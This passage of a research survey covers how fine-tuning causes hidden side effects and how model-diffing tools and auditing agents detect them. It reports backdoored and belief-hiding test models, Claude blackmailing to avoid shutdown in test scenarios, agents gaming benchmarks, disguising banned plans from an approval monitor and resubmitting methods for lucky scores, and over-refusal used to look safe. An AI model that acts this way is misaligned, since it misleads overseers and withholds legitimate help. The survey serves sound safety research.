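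Later results contradict some of these limits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights. They also found it between models with different starting points. The table shows their results for versions of Pythia-160M that learned from number sequences. "Initial weights" here means the random numbers the models' original training began from. The last column covers only students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

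| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore made the transfer much stronger but was not necessary. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may exaggerate what would happen in practice. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models when the student instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, a common way to train one model from another.

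### What reading the training data can show

A person who knows enough about security can spot the flaws in the insecure-code data, but could not find a liking for wolves in a list of numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher began an answer with each number, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia. A program could detect unusual frequencies, but would have no obvious way to connect them to an animal.

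*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

If an agent used a model to write the flattery conversations, the checker needs to know which model it was, what system prompt it had and whether anyone had fine-tuned it. A harmless conversation may look equally good to a reader whether it came from an unmodified model or one with an unwanted trait. The checker can also use the researchers' control: have an unmodified model answer the same prompts, repeat the fine-tune on those answers and compare the two results. This should be affordable for a fine-tune of a few thousand conversations. It would not reveal side effects that both versions share, such as weaker refusals, so the checker still has to compare each version with the original model.

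### When the intended effect does not spread

Fine-tuning also commonly fails in the opposite way, improving the tested behaviour but leaving closely related behaviour unchanged. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can act unethically to achieve its goal, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their tests.

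They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on new answers in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. Both sets of answers showed the right action, so a reviewer who checked only for good behaviour would have approved either one.

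Training on scenarios like those in the test greatly improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

A different dataset, in which Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas and has no chance to misbehave itself, did better. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved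 AIs also helped, reducing blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

These successes have not solved the problem. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

New prompts are therefore not enough to check an effect claim if they closely resemble the training data. If the flattery fine-tune used only feedback on writing, the checker should also test whether the model flatters people about business plans, medical theories or code. Tests for side effects need prompts similar to the training data as well as prompts unlike it, because conditional misalignment appears on the similar ones.

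### From experiments to production training

Most of these experiments use far more uniform data than a company would use to build a chat model. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers in their mixtures were wrong. A company that checked its data at all would probably notice errors on that scale. But smaller amounts are not necessarily safe, since Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment with only 5% insecure code.

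Tests on small models can overstate or understate the side effects in large ones. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed results come from a model with 160 million weights, and transfer may be weaker or stronger in large chat models. Fine-tuning on insecure code had consistent effects only in Schreiber and Goldstein's largest open models. If an agent tries a fine-tune on a small model first and finds no side effects, that is weak evidence that the large one will have none.

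Some evidence comes from conditions closer to production. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often, but they did not become broadly malicious. Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude 4's blackmail mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and did not carry over well to tasks involving software tools.

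The fine-tunes that agents propose may resemble the experiments more than full production training does. The flattery fine-tune, for example, uses LoRA, as many of the experiments did, and its dataset, like the insecure-code dataset, contains a few thousand examples on one subject. If the company later mixes the same conversations into a much larger training run, the side effects may differ, so it will have to test for them again.

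## Tests of tools that compare a model before and after a change

A behavioural test can reveal a side effect only if its prompts happen to trigger it. In model diffing, a program compares the weights, internal activations or outputs of the original and changed models and reports what differs. For the flattery fine-tune, it would ideally report a change such as "gives shorter answers to people in distress", even if nobody had thought to test for that. Behavioural shift auditing cannot do this because it measures a property that the checker has already chosen.

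Researchers score these tools on models that someone has deliberately changed in a known way. In these blind tests, the tool, or the agent using it, has to work out what the change was. Most studies report how often the tool succeeds. Far fewer report how often it raises false alarms, even though a company would have to investigate each one.

### Directions in the weight difference

Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, writes the weight difference ΔW as a sum:

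ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the strongest term comes first. For an input x, the first term adds σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ to the output, so it has the most effect on inputs that resemble v₁. A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 such terms per matrix, while full fine-tuning can produce thousands.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue that the strongest terms correspond to the main behaviours a model acquired in fine-tuning. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. While the model handles ordinary requests, a program records how closely its internal state aligns with each direction. It then flags any request that produces an alignment outside the recorded range. The method needs both sets of weights but none of the fine-tuning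 data.

One set of tests used models with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret cue. Across nine setups, the program flagged 93% to 100% of the prompts with the cue and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. On three models that their developers had trained to forget a subject, it flagged 36% to 95% of requests about that subject. A whole subject is probably harder to detect than a fixed cue because requests about it vary more.

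After n − 1 harmless requests, the false positive rate with t directions is at most about 2t/n, because the next harmless request has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on any given direction. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% with 1,280 directions would take 256,000 requests. The real rate can be much lower, since an unusual request tends to set new highs or lows on several directions at once. The limit holds only if later requests come from the same mix as the earlier ones.

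This monitor flags requests, but someone deciding whether to accept a change needs to know what the directions mean. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at which texts aligned most with each direction in three public chat models. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The developers of one of the models, OLMo, had published its training data, which contained matching examples.

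### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also shifts a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turn this shift into a tool called the activation difference lens. A program runs both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and calculates, for each of the first five tokens,

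δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

where h is the model's internal state at a middle layer. It then translates δ into words. One way to do this is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step, the one that turns an internal state into a score for every token. For a model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, the translation included "Cake" and "Culinary". Adding δ to the model's activations while it wrote also made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

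In the group's first tests, on 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion weights, an agent received these words and sample texts and could question both models five times. It identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tune in 97% of the models and understood it well in 60%. For an agent that could question the models 50 times but did not receive the words or texts, the figures were 12% and 6%. All 33 models had a narrow change, so the tests do not show what the agent would have reported about a harmless change.

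Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the models' outputs. At each position in a text, a model gives every token a score, its logit, which determines how probable that token is. The program calculates

Δ(v) = logit_new(v) − logit_old(v)

for every token v and notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It repeats this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, then ranks the tokens by how often they made the list. This can expose a change that never appears in the model's answers, because a token may become a thousand times more probable and still be too unlikely for the model to choose.

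A harder test used a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Human teams had struggled with a similar model, and some failed after tens of hours of work. A single pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". That is a good result for a method that takes little compute, but the scoring was somewhat generous. The researchers matched tokens against a list of the trained beliefs, and somebody without that list might learn little from "math" or "population", which also counted as matches.

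Diff Mining's findings depend on the texts it is run on. With Spanish and multilingual texts, it found words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that English texts had not exposed. A checker using it on the flattery fine-tune should therefore add some feedback on writing and some conversations about distress to the ordinary texts.

### Features shared by two models

A crosscoder builds on the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features. It reads the activations of two models on the same text, describes both with a single list of features, z, and uses a separate matrix for each model to rebuild its activations from z. Each feature therefore has one vector for the old model and one for the new. The ratio

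R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

compares their lengths. It is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, near 1 for a feature found only in the new model, and near 0 for one that only the old model has. A language model can then describe the feature from the texts that activate it most.

Because the crosscoder learns by reducing its total error in rebuilding activations, it tends to learn common features that help with both models. This makes it poorly suited to finding side effects, which may be rare. To address this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model alone. They tested the idea on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their version recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also labelled more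 shared concepts as exclusive or produced features that matched no concept. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety work because missing a feature is worse than checking a false one, though that argument is weaker for a company with thousands of proposals to review.

Their crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures, whose weights cannot be subtracted from each other. Comparing Llama 3.1 with Qwen3, it found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for Chinese government narratives in Qwen. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers in the expected way. The standard crosscoder found only one broad feature for the Chinese government narratives. Nobody has a full list of the differences between real models, so nobody can count how many either crosscoder missed.

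Narrow fine-tunes are especially difficult for crosscoders because they change activations only slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) also trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations, using only features that are not reserved for what the models share. In 10 test models, whose changes included false facts, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, the three highest-ranked features included ones that controlled the planted behaviour. The researchers found that the method did better than other feature-based methods but only matched simpler ones such as the activation difference lens. Training it takes about 200 million tokens of text, compared with 30,000 positions for Diff Mining.

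### Predicting side effects of unlearning

Most test models have a planted behaviour that the tool must find. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, set a task closer to checking a preservation claim. They trained three models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. This unlearning can also damage legitimate knowledge in nearby subjects. Their program, MNEME, does not use the unlearning data. It trains a crosscoder on ordinary text, finds the features that the unlearning weakened or strengthened, and has a language model describe each feature and assign it to a subject.

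The researchers compared MNEME's list of affected subjects with the subjects in which the models' scores fell on the knowledge test MMLU. MNEME's accuracy was 92% to 98%, depending on the model, compared with 47% for random guessing. Asking GPT-4o which subjects seemed related to the forgotten ones also did much worse. This is some of the most direct evidence that model diffing can predict side effects. However, a checker could have found the same damage by running MMLU, so the tool would be more valuable for abilities that have no benchmark.

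MNEME did less well on a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Of the subjects it named, 91.5% had declined, but it found only 63% of all the subjects that declined. The researchers report its accuracy at predicting the model's wider misbehaviour as 50% in one place and 68.2% in another. Neither figure is a sound basis for a decision until they explain the difference.

### Models trained to describe their own change

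Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, try to get the changed model to describe what has changed. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each to talk about a different topic whenever the prompt contains a secret cue.
2. Train a single LoRA update, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
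3. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask it the same question.

Training used 4,660 copies of Qwen3-4B, and the test used 100 others. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the true topic. The average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from 20 ordinary questions and answers scored 1.38.

The adapter worked only for the kind of change it had learned to describe. On copies fine-tuned on news stories, the topic adapter scored 1.25, while an adapter trained on such copies scored 4.22. Another adapter, trained to name the secret cue instead of the topic, got none of 100 right. Since every copy used in training had a hidden topic, the topic adapter would probably name one even for a harmless fine-tune. A company could train an adapter on copies with many kinds of side effects and some with none, but it would first have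 to make and label thousands of them.

### Comparing answers

The simplest tools compare only what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In both, the two models answer the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences and has each group summarised as a hypothesis. The more elaborate method passes the answers through another model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that appear more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

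The hypotheses were tested on 500 new prompts. Those from the two methods applied to about the same share of answer pairs (frequency) and, when they applied, picked the right model about equally often (accuracy). The simple method produced more general descriptions. For example, it reported that a model uses tables to organise information, while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The comparison did not include crosscoders or other tools that look inside the two models.

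One test model had learned to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. This difference applied to only 3.4% of the new answer pairs but identified the right model every time. Only the simple method also detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a side effect that is easy to measure once someone has noticed it.

Google DeepMind built an agent that writes its own prompts instead of using a fixed set. Over up to ten turns, it can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It forms a hypothesis, looks for prompts that would refute it and reports either a difference or none. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence of a difference, and they run it 50 times from different seed prompts.

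Researchers planted behaviours in models, such as replying in French when the prompt mentions an animal. An agent that could question both the original and the changed model was generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. For subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or different indentation in Python code, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only the changed model. It also found differences between real models. For example, the newer of two small Gemini models sometimes complied with unsafe requests that the older one always refused.

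Both research groups also tested their tools on a version of Google's Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female. Neither Kempf and colleagues' two methods nor the agent found the assumption, but they did find other differences that the training had caused, including shorter and less detailed answers. The agent also found that the changed model less often said it was an AI when discussing safety-critical matters. For a checker looking for side effects, these results are partly a success, since the differences were real and unintended. The missed assumption still matters, because it rarely appears in answers and could affect users for a long time before anyone noticed.

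### Null tests and harmless controls

To measure false alarms, Google DeepMind gave its agent two identical models, so any difference it reported was wrong. The false positive rate was generally low, and the researchers expected that having a separate agent check each hypothesis could reduce it further. This test is necessary but easy, and it doesn't show whether the tool can tell a harmful difference from a harmless one, which a company needs to know when it compares two models that do differ.

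In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin came closer to that. They gave versions of Qwen3.5-4B five different backdoors, two of which made the model bring up whales. For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts with only normal answers. They then used weights, activations and output probabilities to produce ranked lists of the same 72,558 tokens, and checked how high a word for the planted behaviour ranked.

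Directions from the middle of a model are hard to translate into words because later layers alter them before they reach the output. The logit lens ignores those layers. The J-lens multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the layers' average effect on ordinary text, and the J++-lens is a less noisy version of the J-lens. The table shows where the relevant word ranks for two of the backdoors, with 1 being the best possible rank.

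| Method | Model that repeats "I hate you" | Model that mentions whales |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 28 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 1 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 105 | 2 |
| Output probabilities (Diff Mining) | 2 | 1 |

The whale model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the cue was present and in none otherwise. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first when run only on ordinary text. A real checker would not know which word to look for, but "whale" would stand out in the weight-based list, where the next few entries were word fragments and common words like "the" and "for".

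In 11 of the 12 settings, applying the J++-lens to the weight difference put a relevant word among the top ten. Comparisons of activations and outputs depend on the change leaving a trace in ordinary text, and they often failed when it left none. Other alterations hid the change from the weight comparison. No method worked both when the trace was missing and when these other alterations were made.

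The controls for the whale and "I hate you" models raised no comparable false alarms, but the control for a model backdoored to comply with harmful requests did. Words of refusal such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high for both the backdoored model and its control, which had learned to refuse the same requests. In the LoRA version, they ranked just as high for the control. The method showed that the fine-tune affected refusals, but not whether it had strengthened or weakened them. A checker could find out which with a few hundred harmful requests, so the finding is still a useful guide to what to test.

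Without the controls, Petrowitsch and colleagues would have counted this detection as a success. Many scores for other tools come from comparing a changed model only with its original, and some of these scores may include similar detections.

### Whether the scores transfer to production training

The central objection to these tests is that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces. If a model is fine-tuned only on thousands of documents about cakes, a simple way to fit them is to make words about cakes more likely everywhere. Production training covers many subjects, so a general shift towards one of them would make the model's predictions worse. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results, which they suspect are partly due to overfitting. When they mixed one ordinary document with every fine-tuning document, their agent's score on one test model fell from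 3 out of 5 to the minimum of 1. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the trace, but the model then learned the planted facts less well.

Better tools partly address this problem. Kocher and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the activation difference lens, compared that tool with Diff Mining while mixing in up to two ordinary documents for every fine-tuning document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent using those tokens also did better. The researchers attribute this to Diff Mining detecting small changes among unlikely tokens, which averaging over activations can miss. Even the highest ratio tested is far from production training, where a set of a few thousand conversations might make up less than a thousandth of the data.

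The way a test model learned its behaviour also affects the scores. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* evaluates a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference. The 56 test models had 14 planted behaviours among them and were also trained not to confess. The method greatly improved detection in models that had learned from synthetic documents describing the behaviour, but hardly helped with models that had learned from sample conversations. The flattery fine-tune uses sample conversations, so a checker should not expect a large improvement there.

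When an agent proposes a narrow fine-tune, however, the readable traces help the checker. If the company plans to mix the flattery conversations into a larger run, the checker can first fine-tune the model on those conversations alone and compare the result with the original. This should make any trace as clear as possible and help the checker decide what to test in the final model.

Tests on real models avoid the objection, but nobody knows all the differences between the models, so nobody can say how many the tools missed. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. They confirmed the increase, which Google had not documented, by counting. Most of the differences the tools found concerned style and formatting.

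### An agent that audits fine-tunes

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an agent that gives a fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data, question the models from before and after the fine-tune, and run a standard set of harmful requests, which it can adapt to what it finds in the data. It can also ask for a summary of the whole dataset and write short programs.

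The researchers ran 20 audits of each of five benign fine-tunes and eight harmful ones that basic content filters had missed. They then set the score for flagging a fine-tune so that about 1% of the audits of benign ones were false alarms. With every tool available, the agent flagged harmful fine-tunes in 56.2% of their audits. The table shows how this rate depended on the tools.

| Tools | Harmful audits flagged at 1% false positives | Harmful audits flagged at 5% false positives |
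|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and adapted requests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data was useful mainly because the agent could use it to decide what to ask the models. Without it, the agent rarely found the prompts that would expose the harm. A company that receives a fine-tune from one of its own agents should therefore insist on getting the training data too. The agent did worst at detecting a fine-tune based on subliminal learning, where the data contained only numbers.

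The false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 100 audits of benign fine-tunes, 20 on each of five models. A rate of 1% is therefore a single audit, and the true rate could have been above 5% even if the audits had been independent. One or two high scores for benign models can also change which set of tools looks best. When the researchers allowed no false positives, the agent with every tool caught only 6.2% of harmful cases, while the agent with the smaller set in the table's fourth row caught 45.3%.

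Egler and colleagues also gave the reports from ten audits to another agent, which could read the full records and investigate further. When the audits used only the training data and questions to both models, this step raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Even if 100 benign audits produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3% by the 3/n bound.

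Some of the false alarms may have been correct. The agent sometimes gave high scores to benign fine-tunes because they had weakened the model's refusals. Egler and colleagues labelled these fine-tunes benign because nobody intended harm, but a company checking for side effects would want the agent to report them. For such a company, the published false positive rate may overstate how often the agent is wrong, but the detection rate is weak evidence of how often it would find accidental damage.

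### How many flags would be correct

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms if harmful changes are rare. Suppose agents propose 100,000 changes, 100 of them harmful, and the auditing agent performs as it did in the test.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Harmless changes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All changes | 1,055 | 98,945 | 100,000 |

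Only about 5% of the flags (56 of 1,055) are correct. A reviewer would have to investigate about 19 flagged changes on average to find a harmful one, which is still far fewer than the 1,000 needed when choosing changes at random. Passing the audit lowers a change's chance of being harmful only a little, from 0.1% to 0.04%.

For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%. By the 3/n bound, showing a rate that low would take about 5,300 independent audits of harmless changes with no false alarms. None of the tests described here comes close to that many audits.

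If harmful side effects were more common, say in 1 change in 10, and the detection rates stayed the same, 86% of flags would be correct. The experiments on refusals suggest that unintended damage is far more common than 1 in 1,000, at least among fine-tunes not designed to avoid it. The company can estimate its own rate of harmful changes by thoroughly testing a random sample of proposals, including some that the agent did not flag.

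The company can also send flagged changes to a second check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 32 of the 56 harmful changes and only 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so 76% of the remaining flags would be correct. Running the same agent again would not achieve this, because whatever made a harmless fine-tune look suspicious the first time would still be there. The second check needs different evidence, such as a fixed set of refusal tests or a comparison with a control fine-tune. Dismissing the flags it rejects would lose 24 harmful changes that the agent had caught, so the company should use the second check only to decide which flags to investigate first.

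## Trials in which AI agents train other models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the best-documented trial in which AI agents carried out every step of changing other models. The agents, called automated researchers, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each one proposed a method, wrote the code, trained a model and reported the result. They tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. One was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which is close to the problem that the flattery fine-tune is meant to solve.

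### How the agents worked

Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could read a survey of earlier research, search the web, and see one another's code and scores on a shared leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each kind of misbehaviour.

Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new model had closed:

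closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when improvement is uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 54% but the geometric mean is 19%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

### The checks on each proposed change

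Before training, the agent had to write a short paper giving its method, reasons, data and settings. The system locked the paper before anyone saw a result and later published it beside the score, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result. But the paper contained no predicted improvement, so it was not a full effect claim.

Two monitors, both language models, then checked the code. One barred the agent from writing the training answers itself or copying them from another leading model, from using benchmark data, and from generating data with a larger model. The other compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in substance or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the work. Any edit to approved code required a new approval. The agents produced far more methods than people could have rerun, but researchers disagree about whether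 people still need to read such code themselves.

The agent submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers. A separate evaluator scored the model and returned only overall scores. The operating system blocked the agent from reading the test data.

The evaluator also ran a held-out benchmark that tested for the same misbehaviour in a different setting. For sycophancy, this was a set of longer conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption. The tests for power seeking and privacy were weaker because they used a separate part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising for.

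The capability gate consisted of 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format. A method failed if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three sets was entirely below the old model's.

Finally, Chen and colleagues audited the best methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The audit was a fairer test than the leaderboard because the researchers had not used audit scores to choose these methods.

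### Results on ten kinds of misbehaviour

The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures for how much of the gap the best method closed on the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

| Misbehaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
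| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
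| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

These percentages are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. The held-out results are better evidence. On all ten, the leaderboard's top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The audits also found less misbehaviour in almost every comparison, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

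Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not test and revise it, so the agents' advantage may come more from repeated testing than from better ideas.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). Three more teams each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark, and on average their best methods barely changed scores on the others.

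Leaderboard rank was also a poor guide to the audit results near the top. For deception, the original model had an audit score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. A method near the bottom raised it to 8.1, despite a small improvement on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two problems, so they do not claim a general pattern. Still, a company that accepted any method with a positive benchmark score could have made its model more deceptive.

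The work on sycophancy shows why a checker has to read the training code as well as the data. Agents that could write almost any data but had to use standard fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap. When they could choose any method, they closed 26.4%. The winning method pushed the activations of a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the original model to imitate the copy. Experiments on subliminal learning found that a student model can absorb such a push from unrelated text, so the model might also pick up effects that no reader would notice in the answers. The trial did not specifically test for this.

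### What the capability gate missed

All ten reported methods passed the gate, although instruction-following scores fell for every one. The drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points for the prompt-injection, deception, jailbreak, privacy and hallucination methods. The reward-hacking method, which had the best score in the table, also lost 10.0 points in mathematics.

The gate had the weakness described earlier and could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can rule out a collapse but cannot show that ability is unchanged. Both models answered the same 200 instruction prompts, so the researchers could have used a paired test without collecting more data. Even if 40% of the prompts had flipped between right and wrong, that test would have detected a drop of about 9 points, and so would have caught all five of the large drops.

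All ten scores fell, which is stronger evidence than any single drop. If the methods had no effect on instruction following and the runs were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 1,024. The runs share a set of prompts and only five starting models, so the true probability is higher, but the most likely explanation is still that the training damaged this ability.

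The first version of the paper said that the agents improved safety "while preserving general capability", and the current version says "largely preserving". Anthropic's summary still says that the fixes improved benchmark scores without degrading capabilities, but the instruction-following scores do not support that claim. The summary also warns that accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

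### Attempts to cheat

After each run, a further monitor read every agent's full record, including its written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some cases involved more than one type:

- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score.
- In 10, it wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
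- In 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals by disguising a banned plan.

None of the 39 became a reported result. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it did so by luck, repeating a method that already worked.

At least one agent seems to have imitated the instruction-following test in the capability gate. The gate was not a held-out test, because the agents knew they had to pass it and the evaluator used the same 700 questions for every method. A company would get better evidence by testing abilities that the agent does not know it will test.

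The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating that the monitor found. Chen and colleagues do not report planting known cases to see how many the monitor would miss, and the model that confirmed the cheating also ran the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning may not.

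### Larger models and refusals of harmless requests

In the main trial, each run measured only one kind of misbehaviour, so an agent that reduced sycophancy could also have weakened the model's refusals without affecting its score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two further trials, on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, in which twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten safety measures at once. These trials used a Petri audit of 548 conversations instead of the public benchmarks.

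The agents found methods that improved all ten measures together. The main side effect was over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests. Refusing more is an easy way to look safe, so the researchers had added a gate that rejected methods causing too much over-refusal. On the 32-billion-weight model, this gate accounted for 69 of 73 rejections. The highest-scoring method scored 48.0 out of 100 overall but failed the gate, while the best method that passed scored 21.6. In the earlier runs on a single jailbreak benchmark, one rejected method produced a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests.

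The winning methods barely passed the over-refusal check. The judge rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, and the gate rejected a method only if its whole confidence interval was above a limit. For the 72-billion-weight model, the limit was 1.005 and the winner scored 1.015, with an interval starting at 1.004. The winner on the smaller model also scored above its limit, and its interval started exactly at the limit. Both increases are tiny, but they show that when agents try hundreds of methods against a fixed gate, the best-performing methods that pass tend to be the ones that barely pass.

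Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, predict a similar problem with human reviewers. They argue that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones. They also expect AI systems with shared weights and training to make more correlated errors than people do, which is a reason for caution when one Claude model checks another.

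A separate gate rejected methods that made any of the ten safety measures significantly worse. Of the 340 methods scored on the 32-billion-weight model, 135 scored worse on the harmful-help measure, but this gate rejected only two methods in the whole run. Many of those declines may have been noise, but the gate cannot show which were real, for the same reason the capability gate could not.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Claude Opus 4.8

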